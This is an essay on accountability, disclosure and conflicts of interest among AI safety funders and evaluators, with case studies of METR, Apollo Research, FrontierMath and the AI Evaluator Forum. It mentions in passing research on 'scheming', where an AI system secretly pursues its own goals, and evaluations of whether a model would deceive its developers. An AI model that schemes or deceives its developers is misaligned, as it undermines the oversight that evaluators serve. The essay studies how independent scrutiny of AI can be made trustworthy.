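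Accountability can also lead people to give weight to irrelevant information. In the late 1980s Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades. Irrelevant facts about a student made the predictions less extreme than the useful evidence justified, and this effect was larger among people who expected to explain their answers. Those people seem to have tried to use everything they were given. Someone who writes a policy report for hostile readers may similarly cite many sources that don't matter to its conclusions.

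The few tests on working professionals are less encouraging than the laboratory results. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, put advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. A more recent study, *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, found that accountability did not significantly reduce self-interest in people's moral judgements. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* draws a consistent conclusion from earlier research, that accountability reduces a bias only when the bias comes from inattention. Publication should therefore catch many arithmetical errors, but it will probably do much less to reduce the bias of an analyst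 who wants a bill to pass.

### Judging the method or judging the result

Readers can judge a safety group by how it reasons or by whether it turns out to be right. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) examines this choice for US intelligence analysts, who also have to make predictions about rare and disputed events.

Judging how an organisation reasons seems fairer than judging whether it was right, because nobody can foresee everything. Under American intelligence rules, analysts are already expected to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that such rules can become a bureaucratic ritual in which analysts work hard to appear rigorous to their superiors. A safety group could also state its confidence in every claim and still be wrong about the important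 questions.

Results are harder to fake, but people still find ways. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Similarly, a group can improve its forecasting record by predicting easy things. A warning about AI risk can also prevent the event it predicts. If a group forecasts a serious accident and legislators respond with a good law that prevents it, the group's record looks worse because its campaign succeeded. Another group might defend an exaggerated forecast by arguing that underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating it, an argument Tetlock and Mellers list among the standard excuses.

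These difficulties are smaller for forecasts about the steps leading to a disaster. A group can predict how many companies will publish an audit by a certain date, or whether models will pass a particular test of hacking ability. Readers can check such predictions within a year or two. If most of them are wrong, everyone, including the group's own staff, should be less confident about its larger claims.

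### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and most members assumed that the tapes did not survive. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a delay of about five years. Economists can therefore compare what members said when they thought their exact words would stay private with what they said once they knew those words would be published.

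In a 2008 paper, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997 to code whether each member agreed with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Votes would have missed most of the disagreement, because Meade had earlier found that members voiced disagreement about 30 per cent of the time but voted against the decision only about 7.5 per cent of the time. After the Fed decided in 1993 to publish the transcripts, members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Publication is a plausible cause, but Greenspan's reputation also grew during the 1990s, which would have given members another reason to defer to him.

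In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with this problem by comparing new members of the committee with experienced ones. They analysed the meetings of Greenspan's tenure, from 1987 to 2006, with a statistical method that groups words into topics if they tend to appear together. New members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them most. Anything that influenced everyone equally drops out of the comparison.

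The researchers found both of the effects that theory predicts. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, which members can prepare for, new members showed what the researchers call discipline by covering more topics and using more figures than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, new members showed conformity by joining in the back-and-forth less, covering fewer topics and keeping closer to Greenspan's. To find out which effect was larger, the researchers measured how far other members later took up the topics a new member had raised. New members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that discipline had outweighed conformity.

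That conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign that someone said something useful, and measures of speech can't show whether the committee set better interest rates. In February 1994, only months after the transcript policy changed, the Federal Reserve also began announcing its decisions on the day of the meeting, which may have affected new members too. Even so, the distinction between prepared and unprepared discussion is useful to a safety group. A junior researcher will probably write a better memo if she knows it will become public, but she may be slower to tell the director that he is wrong if she knows the same about a recording of the staff meeting.

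In "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), Prat had already explained in theory why watching people can make their decisions worse. He distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. In an example with invented numbers, a foundation's grant officer has to choose between a famous university laboratory and an unknown newcomer.

1. The laboratory is the better choice 80 per cent of the time.
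2. Half of all officers are excellent, and their hunches are always right. The other half are ordinary, and their hunches are right 75 per cent of the time. No officer knows which kind she is.
3. An excellent officer has a hunch in favour of the newcomer 20 per cent of the time. An ordinary officer has one 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35 per cent of the time, because some of her hunches are mistakes.
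4. When an officer has such a hunch, the chance that the newcomer really is better is (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.35), or about 64 per cent. The foundation would want her to back the newcomer.
5. Her board sees only whom she picked, and assumes that officers follow their hunches. If she picks the newcomer, the board will put the chance that she is excellent at 0.10 ÷ 0.275, about 36 per cent. If she picks the laboratory, it will put the chance at 0.40 ÷ 0.725, about 55 per cent.

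An officer who cares about her reputation therefore ignores her hunch and funds the laboratory, and the foundation makes a worse grant. If the board will also learn which choice was better, she should follow her hunch, because she will be right 64 per cent of the time instead of 36. In Prat's model, as in this example, publishing decisions does less harm when people can also see the consequences.

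A funder that publishes its list of grants should therefore also publish how they turned out. This is easy enough for a grant to train fifty researchers, but much harder for one meant to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can tell whether the catastrophe would have happened without the grant. Funders of AI safety work will feel some of this pressure to conform however much they publish. Public officials face similar problems, and *Over-Accountability*, by the law professors Gersen and Stephenson, surveys how accountability distorts their decisions.

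### GiveWell's mistakes and Open Philanthropy's retreat

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has probably gone further than any comparable organisation in publishing its reasoning. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007 and criticised charities for revealing so little about their results. At the end of that year Karnofsky asked on the website MetaFilter how to find a good charity, then used another account to recommend GiveWell without saying that he ran it. Other users worked out who he was within hours. GiveWell's board demoted him and fined him $5,000, and the organisation still describes the episode on a public page about its mistakes.

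The scandal counts against the self-discipline argument. Karnofsky had built an organisation around openness and knew that strangers could check what he wrote, yet he still did something he could not defend. Evidently, people who expect scrutiny of their research may still misbehave where they don't expect to be checked. The list of mistakes is more encouraging, because it reminds donors of an embarrassing story they would otherwise have forgotten. But GiveWell's staff choose what goes on the list, so its length is a poor measure of how many mistakes they have made.

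Better evidence comes from cases where shared calculations let people find errors. In 2011 GiveWell examined an influential estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. GiveWell had used the figure itself. When it obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate, it found five errors, and the corrected figure was about $326. Many experts had read the published figure, but they could not have found the errors without the spreadsheet.

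In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, noticed that GiveWell's own model of deworming assumed that the benefits to people's incomes did not fade over time. GiveWell accepted the criticism, thought it might lower the estimated value of deworming by 10 to 30 per cent, and paid the institute $20,000. Both cases support publishing calculations, but they are evidence that outsiders catch errors. The self-discipline argument claims that insiders will catch them first, yet GiveWell's staff had known for years that anyone could check their model and still missed the problem.

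Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and in 2016 he explained why it would publish less than he had once hoped. Public write-ups took a lot of staff time, partly because a careless sentence could harm a grantee or damage a relationship. Public readers rarely offered criticism that changed a decision. The most useful feedback tended to come from experts his staff could approach privately.

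This deserves some weight, since Karnofsky had tried the opposite policy for years and had no obvious wish to find it wasteful. But he was mostly considering how publishing helped or hurt Open Philanthropy. Other donors, rejected applicants and researchers deciding what to work on also learn from a funder's reasons, and when it stops publishing them, the loss falls mostly on those people. Private experts are also a poor substitute in one respect, because the funder chooses whom to ask, and many of the people who know most about AI safety depend on its grants.

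### Writing so that readers can check

Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, wrote a guide called "Reasoning Transparency" in 2017 for researchers who want readers to know how much to believe them. He recommends that they open with a summary of their main conclusions, say which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each important claim and what kind of support it has. Readers should know whether a claim rests on a thorough reading of the research, a skim of two papers, or only a feeling.

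An invented campaign group might begin with this sentence on its website:

> Experts agree that mandatory incident reporting will prevent AI disasters.

After applying Muehlhauser's advice, the group might write:

> We think there is about a 65 per cent chance that a law making AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours would lead, within three years, to at least one important safety fix that would not otherwise have happened. Our main reason is that incident reports have helped to make flying safer. We have read two reviews of aviation reporting but have not studied other industries. The comparison could fail because the best-known American scheme for pilots is voluntary and gives them some protection from penalties, while this law would fine companies. Companies might respond by defining "incident" very narrowly. If large companies report fewer than five incidents in total in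 the first two years, we will stop recommending this kind of law. Four of the six experts we spoke to supported the bill, but we chose all six ourselves.

The new version is much easier to criticise. Someone who knows about aviation can say whether the voluntary scheme is a fair comparison, and a sceptic can ask why the group picked those six experts. Writing it may also have changed what the group believes. Its claim has gone from "prevent AI disasters" to "at least one important safety fix", which is probably all its evidence ever supported. But the new version is also more than ten times as long, few voters would finish it, and an opposing lobbyist could quote the sentence about narrow definitions on its own. A group could keep a short statement on its front page, provided the statement claims no more than the long version.

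Even careful write-ups can mislead. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and donor who has published records of his own giving for years, warned in 2016 that people mostly make decisions through a messy process they don't fully understand. The published explanation is usually tidy, contains only respectable considerations and reflects well on its author. Writers unintentionally leave out things that would make them or their friends look bad. Kaufman also blamed readers, because if they respond harshly when an organisation admits to a failure that nobody would have discovered, other organisations will learn to keep quiet.

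Dated documents partly remedy tidying. A memo that staff wrote before choosing a position, including their forecasts and doubts, is better evidence of how they decided than an account written afterwards. It also comes closer to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's condition about timing, as long as the staff knew when they wrote it that the group would publish it.

### Being wrong in public

In December 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for making advanced AI safe. Rob Bensinger wrote the post on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. OpenAI had already published its plan. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but praised the company for writing it down, because a written plan puts an organisation's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice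 conflicts between them. They accepted that a company might leave sensitive details vague. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one.

A commenter asked why MIRI had not shown the companies a draft, since they could have corrected it. Bensinger replied that a duty to consult organisations before criticising them would prevent a lot of criticism. He also thought that people in the field should sometimes "screw up in public" and let others correct them. Polished work hides the disagreements that went into it, and he wanted readers to see any flaws in MIRI's reasoning so they could judge how much weight to give it. He said people should trust MIRI less if he was wrong about the companies.

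Bensinger's critics had a good reply. One pointed out that MIRI's staff were paid for this work and that people took them seriously whatever they wrote. When someone that prominent publishes a hasty criticism, less established people who disagree may decide to say nothing. Another commenter thought that vague hunches and first impressions do the most harm on the uncertain and disputed questions where he wanted more of them, and doubted that forum readers would spend the time needed to review difficult work.

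Both sides are right about different kinds of writing. A rough idea about how AI systems might behave does little harm if it is wrong, and early criticism may save its author months. A claim that a named company has no safety plan can damage the company's reputation, and the writer could have checked it with one email before publishing. The same distinction would suit a safety group's own publications. The group could share tentative research early, clearly labelled, and take more care over accusations and over advice that legislators might act on.

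MIRI's argument applies to safety groups as much as to AI companies, since funders and campaigns also rely on assumptions that may conflict. But publishing a plan can lead an organisation to defend it, as the 1989 experiment would predict. Habryka makes a similar point about integrity, arguing that an organisation punished for departing from its stated principles will hold on to them long after the evidence has turned against them. MIRI suggested that companies publish branching plans, which set out in advance what they will do depending on how a crucial uncertainty resolves. An organisation with such a plan can change course without appearing to break its word.

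### Open to everyone, reviewed by friends

AI safety researchers already publish a great deal, much of it free on LessWrong or as preprints, and some of it attracts detailed comments within a day. Critics inside and outside the field complain that most commenters share the researchers' assumptions. By Lerner and Tetlock's standard, these commenters are the wrong audience for improving reasoning, because the researchers already know their views.

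For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and eight of them thought the field was too insular. Two wanted more contact with universities, partly because work that appears only on forums gets less peer review. The sample was small, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts, thought some groups had also been too secretive about research they considered dangerous to publish. McLean reports the argument that secrecy is a sign of weak results, since hidden work receives little criticism and people are tempted to share impressive results.

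Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small field in which funders, evaluators and company researchers often share offices, friends and sometimes homes in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. The article quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers were eager to find language and read too much into what they saw. The paper warns that safety researchers, who sincerely worry about rogue AI, may over-interpret their results in the same way. It treats the risk as serious and calls for better evidence for that reason.

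Researchers have some defensible reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Academic reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. Other reasons are harder to defend. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside academia often told him they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

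A group can publish its work on the day it finishes and still get outside review by paying for one afterwards. It could hire a statistician or a specialist in another field who has no grant from the same funder and no known opinion about AI risk, and promise before seeing the review to publish it in full. Habryka recommended something close to this, but with a trusted friend as the reviewer. A stranger would know less about AI than the group does, but would be more likely to ask what it meant by a vague word such as "most".

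## Does disclosing money and personal ties make a safety group independent?

Publishing a donor list doesn't make a safety group independent. A group is independent only if nobody with a stake in its findings can reward or punish it for them. If a group would have to close without its largest donor, that donor has as much power over it after the list appears as before, although readers can now take that into account. The group may also struggle to find an outside reviewer who knows the subject and has no grant from the same funder, because a handful of donors pay for much of the field, and publishing a list doesn't change this.

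### A few donors, some with shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion since its launch in 2011, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Most of the money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it funded global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, so the couple still supplied roughly four-fifths. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

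Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports Encode and recommends grants to METR. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his stake into a charitable vehicle, so he won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but the causes he supports will still have more money.

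Much more money of this kind may be coming. Founders and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares that are hard to sell until the companies list on a stock exchange. After that, they can sell the shares or give them to a foundation. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two planned listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would give away nearly $40 billion annually, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations.

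Only part of this money would go to AI safety, and Berger told Smith he has "basically no idea" how much will pass through Coefficient Giving. Smith describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake than others in the rivalry between the two companies.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. If the shares lost half their value before the donors sold them, Ransohoff's $370 billion would become $185 billion and the yearly giving would fall to $18.5 billion. An evaluator that found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model could therefore reduce the money available for its own future grants. One report would rarely move a share price that far, and the conflict shrinks once donors have sold their shares and bought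 something else. Readers would still want to know whether a donor has sold, which ordinary donor lists don't include.

Donors can also bias a group towards overstating the danger, because many give out of fear of a catastrophe and might lose interest if the group reported that the danger was small.

### Staff, friends and free access

The companies, funders and evaluators are connected by marriage and job moves as well as money. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and now works there. Ajeya Cotra moved to METR from Open Philanthropy, and Tom Cunningham from OpenAI.

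In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Few foundations would have published so much. Readers learned about these ties, but they still had to guess whether someone without them would have made the grant.

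These ties can arise innocently, because until recently most people who understood the largest AI models worked at the companies that built them or knew someone who did. An evaluator that refused to hire any of them would be independent but probably not very good at its work. But people who have shared a house don't lose their loyalties when one of them changes jobs, and it is harder to list friendships in a disclosure than grants.

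Evaluators also need access to unreleased models, which only the company can give, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse next time. The company can also control what the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

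That arrangement is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to take METR's word for evidence they can't see. They will be less willing to do that if they doubt its independence.

### Two ways for an evaluator to be paid

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on company money. METR explains its funding on its *About* page, and Apollo describes its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

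| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from AI companies for evaluations | None | Generally a fair market rate, never tied to the result |
| Other support from those companies | Free use of their models | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to |
| Donations from AI companies' employees | Refused | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| Staff with a conflict | METR reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Anyone with a financial interest stays out of that evaluation |
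| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, since 2026 |

METR used to accept donations from individual staff at AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now bans donations from these employees, including gifts made at their direction, so an OpenAI researcher can't give through an intermediary. With the listings approaching, the ban could cost METR a lot of money.

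The ban has gaps. Someone who leaves Anthropic in March with valuable shares could apparently donate in April. A foundation whose assets are mainly AI shares is not an employee, and METR also accepts money from pooled funds, whose own donors may be harder to trace. METR doesn't put a value on the free model use, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if a company withdrew access. A contract to give technical help to the European AI Office provides a small income that depends on neither donors nor AI companies. METR names many supporters but treats some funding information as confidential, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

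METR uses a thought experiment to assess conflicts of interest among its staff. Staff write down the full details of the conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the result materially less if METR published all of it. Writing down the details is useful because "former employee of OpenAI" might mean someone who left five years ago or someone who still has friends on the team under review.

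But METR's own staff imagine what a reasonable person would think, and they know and like the colleague in question. Whoever applies this test can choose a convenient audience, as with Kant's publicity test. METR could easily fix this by showing some real cases, without names, to a few outsiders such as a judge, an accountant and a critic of AI safety. If the outsiders trusted the assessment less than METR's staff had predicted, METR would know that its staff had imagined someone too lenient.

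Like financial auditors, Apollo charges the companies it examines. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their industry should model itself on older ones. Because Apollo charges a market rate, the company isn't doing it a favour, and the rule against tying pay to results prevents the most obvious form of bribery. Fees also make Apollo less dependent on a few philanthropists, some of whom own AI shares.

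The main risk is that an evaluator will want repeat business. If OpenAI supplied 40 per cent of an evaluator's income and paid every bill whatever the report said, it could still hire somebody else next year, and the evaluator's managers would know that while writing the report. Apollo's rules don't address this, and its published norms don't limit how much of its income may come from one company. Apollo also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, but its rule against outside grants and investments doesn't mention product sales. A recusal rule for financial interests is easy to apply, but it doesn't clearly cover an individual evaluator whose closest friend designed the model.

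METR's policy protects it better against pressure from companies but makes it more reliant on donors. Its model seems clearly preferable if an evaluator's largest donor holds no AI shares and can't influence its reports. The advantage is smaller than it looks if the donor's fortune is in Anthropic stock.

### How Coefficient Giving handles conflicts

A funder has to manage its staff's ties to applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and former employers. The legal team reads it and may tell the other people approving the grant about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant.

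The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, though it sometimes allows this, and forbids them to trade shares on a restricted list. Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. The policy goes further than Transformer's by covering close friends.

However, staff make these disclosures to the lawyers and their managers, and the policy contains no promise to publish them. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the person who turned her down used to live with a competitor. The policy also applies only to team members, so it doesn't cover what Moskovitz or any other donor owns. Publishing every friendship would be intrusive, but Coefficient Giving could state on each large grant's page whether the investigator had a close tie to the grantee and whether someone without such a tie had checked the decision.

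### FrontierMath and a secret sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write them, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. On the same day Epoch posted a revised version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark, though earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

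A pseudonymous LessWrong user drew attention to OpenAI's funding in January 2025 and said that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had forbidden it to reveal OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

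Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed a lot to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked. Most of them told her they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. An honest acknowledgement in December came too late for these mathematicians, who had already done the work. People reading about o3's score complained that they had thought no company had seen the test, when OpenAI had paid for the questions and had most of the answers.

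Later in January, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This did more for the benchmark's credibility than the apology, because anyone comparing the two scores could notice if a model did much better on problems whose answers its developer had seen.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own result from December is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But Epoch published a figure that embarrassed a company that had paid it, which is better evidence of independence than any policy. A group in Epoch's position should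 refuse a contract that forbids it from telling potential contributors who the sponsor is.

### Joe Bak-Coleman on the AI Evaluator Forum

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access like that of employees. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum is a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs. The letter requires that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. It also asks for funding that would continue if an evaluator's conclusions were unwelcome. The signatories include Rob Reich, the critic of unaccountable foundations.

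Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, was unimpressed by the letter's call for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traced money and careers among the Forum's members and repeatedly found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which raises money for METR and others.

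He then applied METR's reasonable-person test to the whole network. He doubted that anyone would call a group named "Cleaner Futures" independent if it inspected BP and Shell and was paid by a charity with money from the companies' investors. He expected people to reply that some billionaires had put their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold their shares. He answered that he was criticising the structure, whatever the motives of individuals, and that the public has to be able to see evaluators as independent.

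The oil comparison is effective but unfair in one respect. Oil companies have paid for research that played down the harm they do, whereas most of these donors pay people to look for dangers, and many worried about AI before they had money in it. A donor with Anthropic shares might also gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, so the donors' interests don't all favour playing down harm. His point about appearances still holds. A voter who learns that investors in Anthropic help fund the people who inspect Anthropic will want more than an assurance that those investors mean well.

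People involved with the Forum answered him by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, which came out in December 2025. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR's staff contributed to it, so evaluators had helped to write the rules by which others would judge them. Five days after his first article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, listed what he saw as holes in the standard:

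- The question about employment covers only people who work for the company, or a direct competitor, during the evaluation. Someone who left last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
- The evaluated company may not control the evaluator, but a rival company may, provided that the evaluator discloses any equity the rival holds.
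- The standard does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back.

His examples are not equally strong. He says that an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that the checklist still recorded "no" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. The fault is more in the checklist than in METR's candour. It is harder to judge whether someone in that position should have worked on the assessment at all, though most auditors would probably say no. He also notes that Cunningham worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not show Cunningham's recent employment there.

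Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a better argument for tighter rules. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may own part of it. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. He thought the assessment looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small shareholding may give it none. Still, a reader can hardly judge Goodfire's findings without knowing about Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company.

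Nobody from the Forum appears to have published a detailed answer to the second article. The open letter had conceded in September that "far more work will be necessary", and several of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could add a look-back period of two or three years and questions about job discussions and donors' shareholdings without excluding anyone. An outright ban on former employees would do much more harm, because it would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

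Some critics within AI safety worry about a different kind of capture. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the community's work on evaluations ended up helping AI companies, and names METR and Apollo among the main examples. An evaluator could pass every test for financial conflicts and still help a company look responsible.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Bak-Coleman's remedies mostly involve more disclosure, but disclosing a conflict can do harm. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, some participants guessed the value of coins in jars they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely told them what to guess.

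When advisers and guessers both earned more for an accurate guess, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When the advisers earned more for a guess that was too high, they suggested about $20 if they kept this incentive secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. The guessers who knew about the incentive allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

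The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. An evaluator that has disclosed its free tokens could similarly feel that it has dealt with the problem, and be less careful to avoid lenient wording in its summary.

The coin experiment probably overstates the danger for safety groups. Its advisers were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect, whereas METR will want people to believe its next report. The advisers also couldn't refuse the incentive. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore does most good when a group commits to it before anyone offers money. If Epoch had promised its contributors in advance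 to name every sponsor, it would have had a strong reason to reject OpenAI's secrecy clause or walk away.

Readers have trouble using disclosures too. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in 2012 that American doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that a company had paid for its trial, even if the trial was rigorous. Someone who dismisses everything from an evaluator with a tie to Anthropic would make the same mistake. A better response is to ask what the tie could have affected, such as the choice of tests or the wording of the conclusion, and check those parts.

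Medicine also supplies the best evidence that sponsorship matters. A 2017 review for Cochrane, which pools the results of medical research, drew on 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with different funders. Company-sponsored studies were about 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and about 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Differences in study quality, as usually measured, did not explain the gap. Sponsors may have picked weak rival treatments for comparison or avoided trials they expected to fail, and readers can't detect either from a well-written methods section.

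The review compared studies, so it doesn't prove that money changed any particular result, and nobody has done anything comparable for AI evaluations. In the closest parallel, a company chooses which model an evaluator may test, for how long and on which questions, and could get a reassuring report from even an honest evaluator. Researchers could begin to measure the problem by having evaluators with different funders test the same model on the same questions and comparing their conclusions.

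### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company

If disclosure leaves the incentives in place, the alternative is to change who hires and pays assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud.

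Under one proposal, each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its investment in developing general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. A leading company investing $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, so five such companies would supply $50 million to $250 million. Evaluators would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period. A company that disliked an evaluator's report could not respond by hiring a more lenient evaluator.

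An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives this idea some support. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of plants. Under the new system, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

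The researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't be credited to the pool alone. Rechecking is also less effective for AI than for smoke. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, and neither can quickly prove the other wrong. Having independent teams repeat evaluations would still catch some errors and make evaluators word their findings more carefully.

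A pooled fund protects evaluators from individual companies better than from the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, to start the fund, and all its members might prefer assessors who ask easy questions. The proposal limits this risk by giving civil society a voice in running the fund and allowing philanthropists to contribute. Koivula and Tlaie also belong to safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, and groups like theirs could benefit from more money for assessments.

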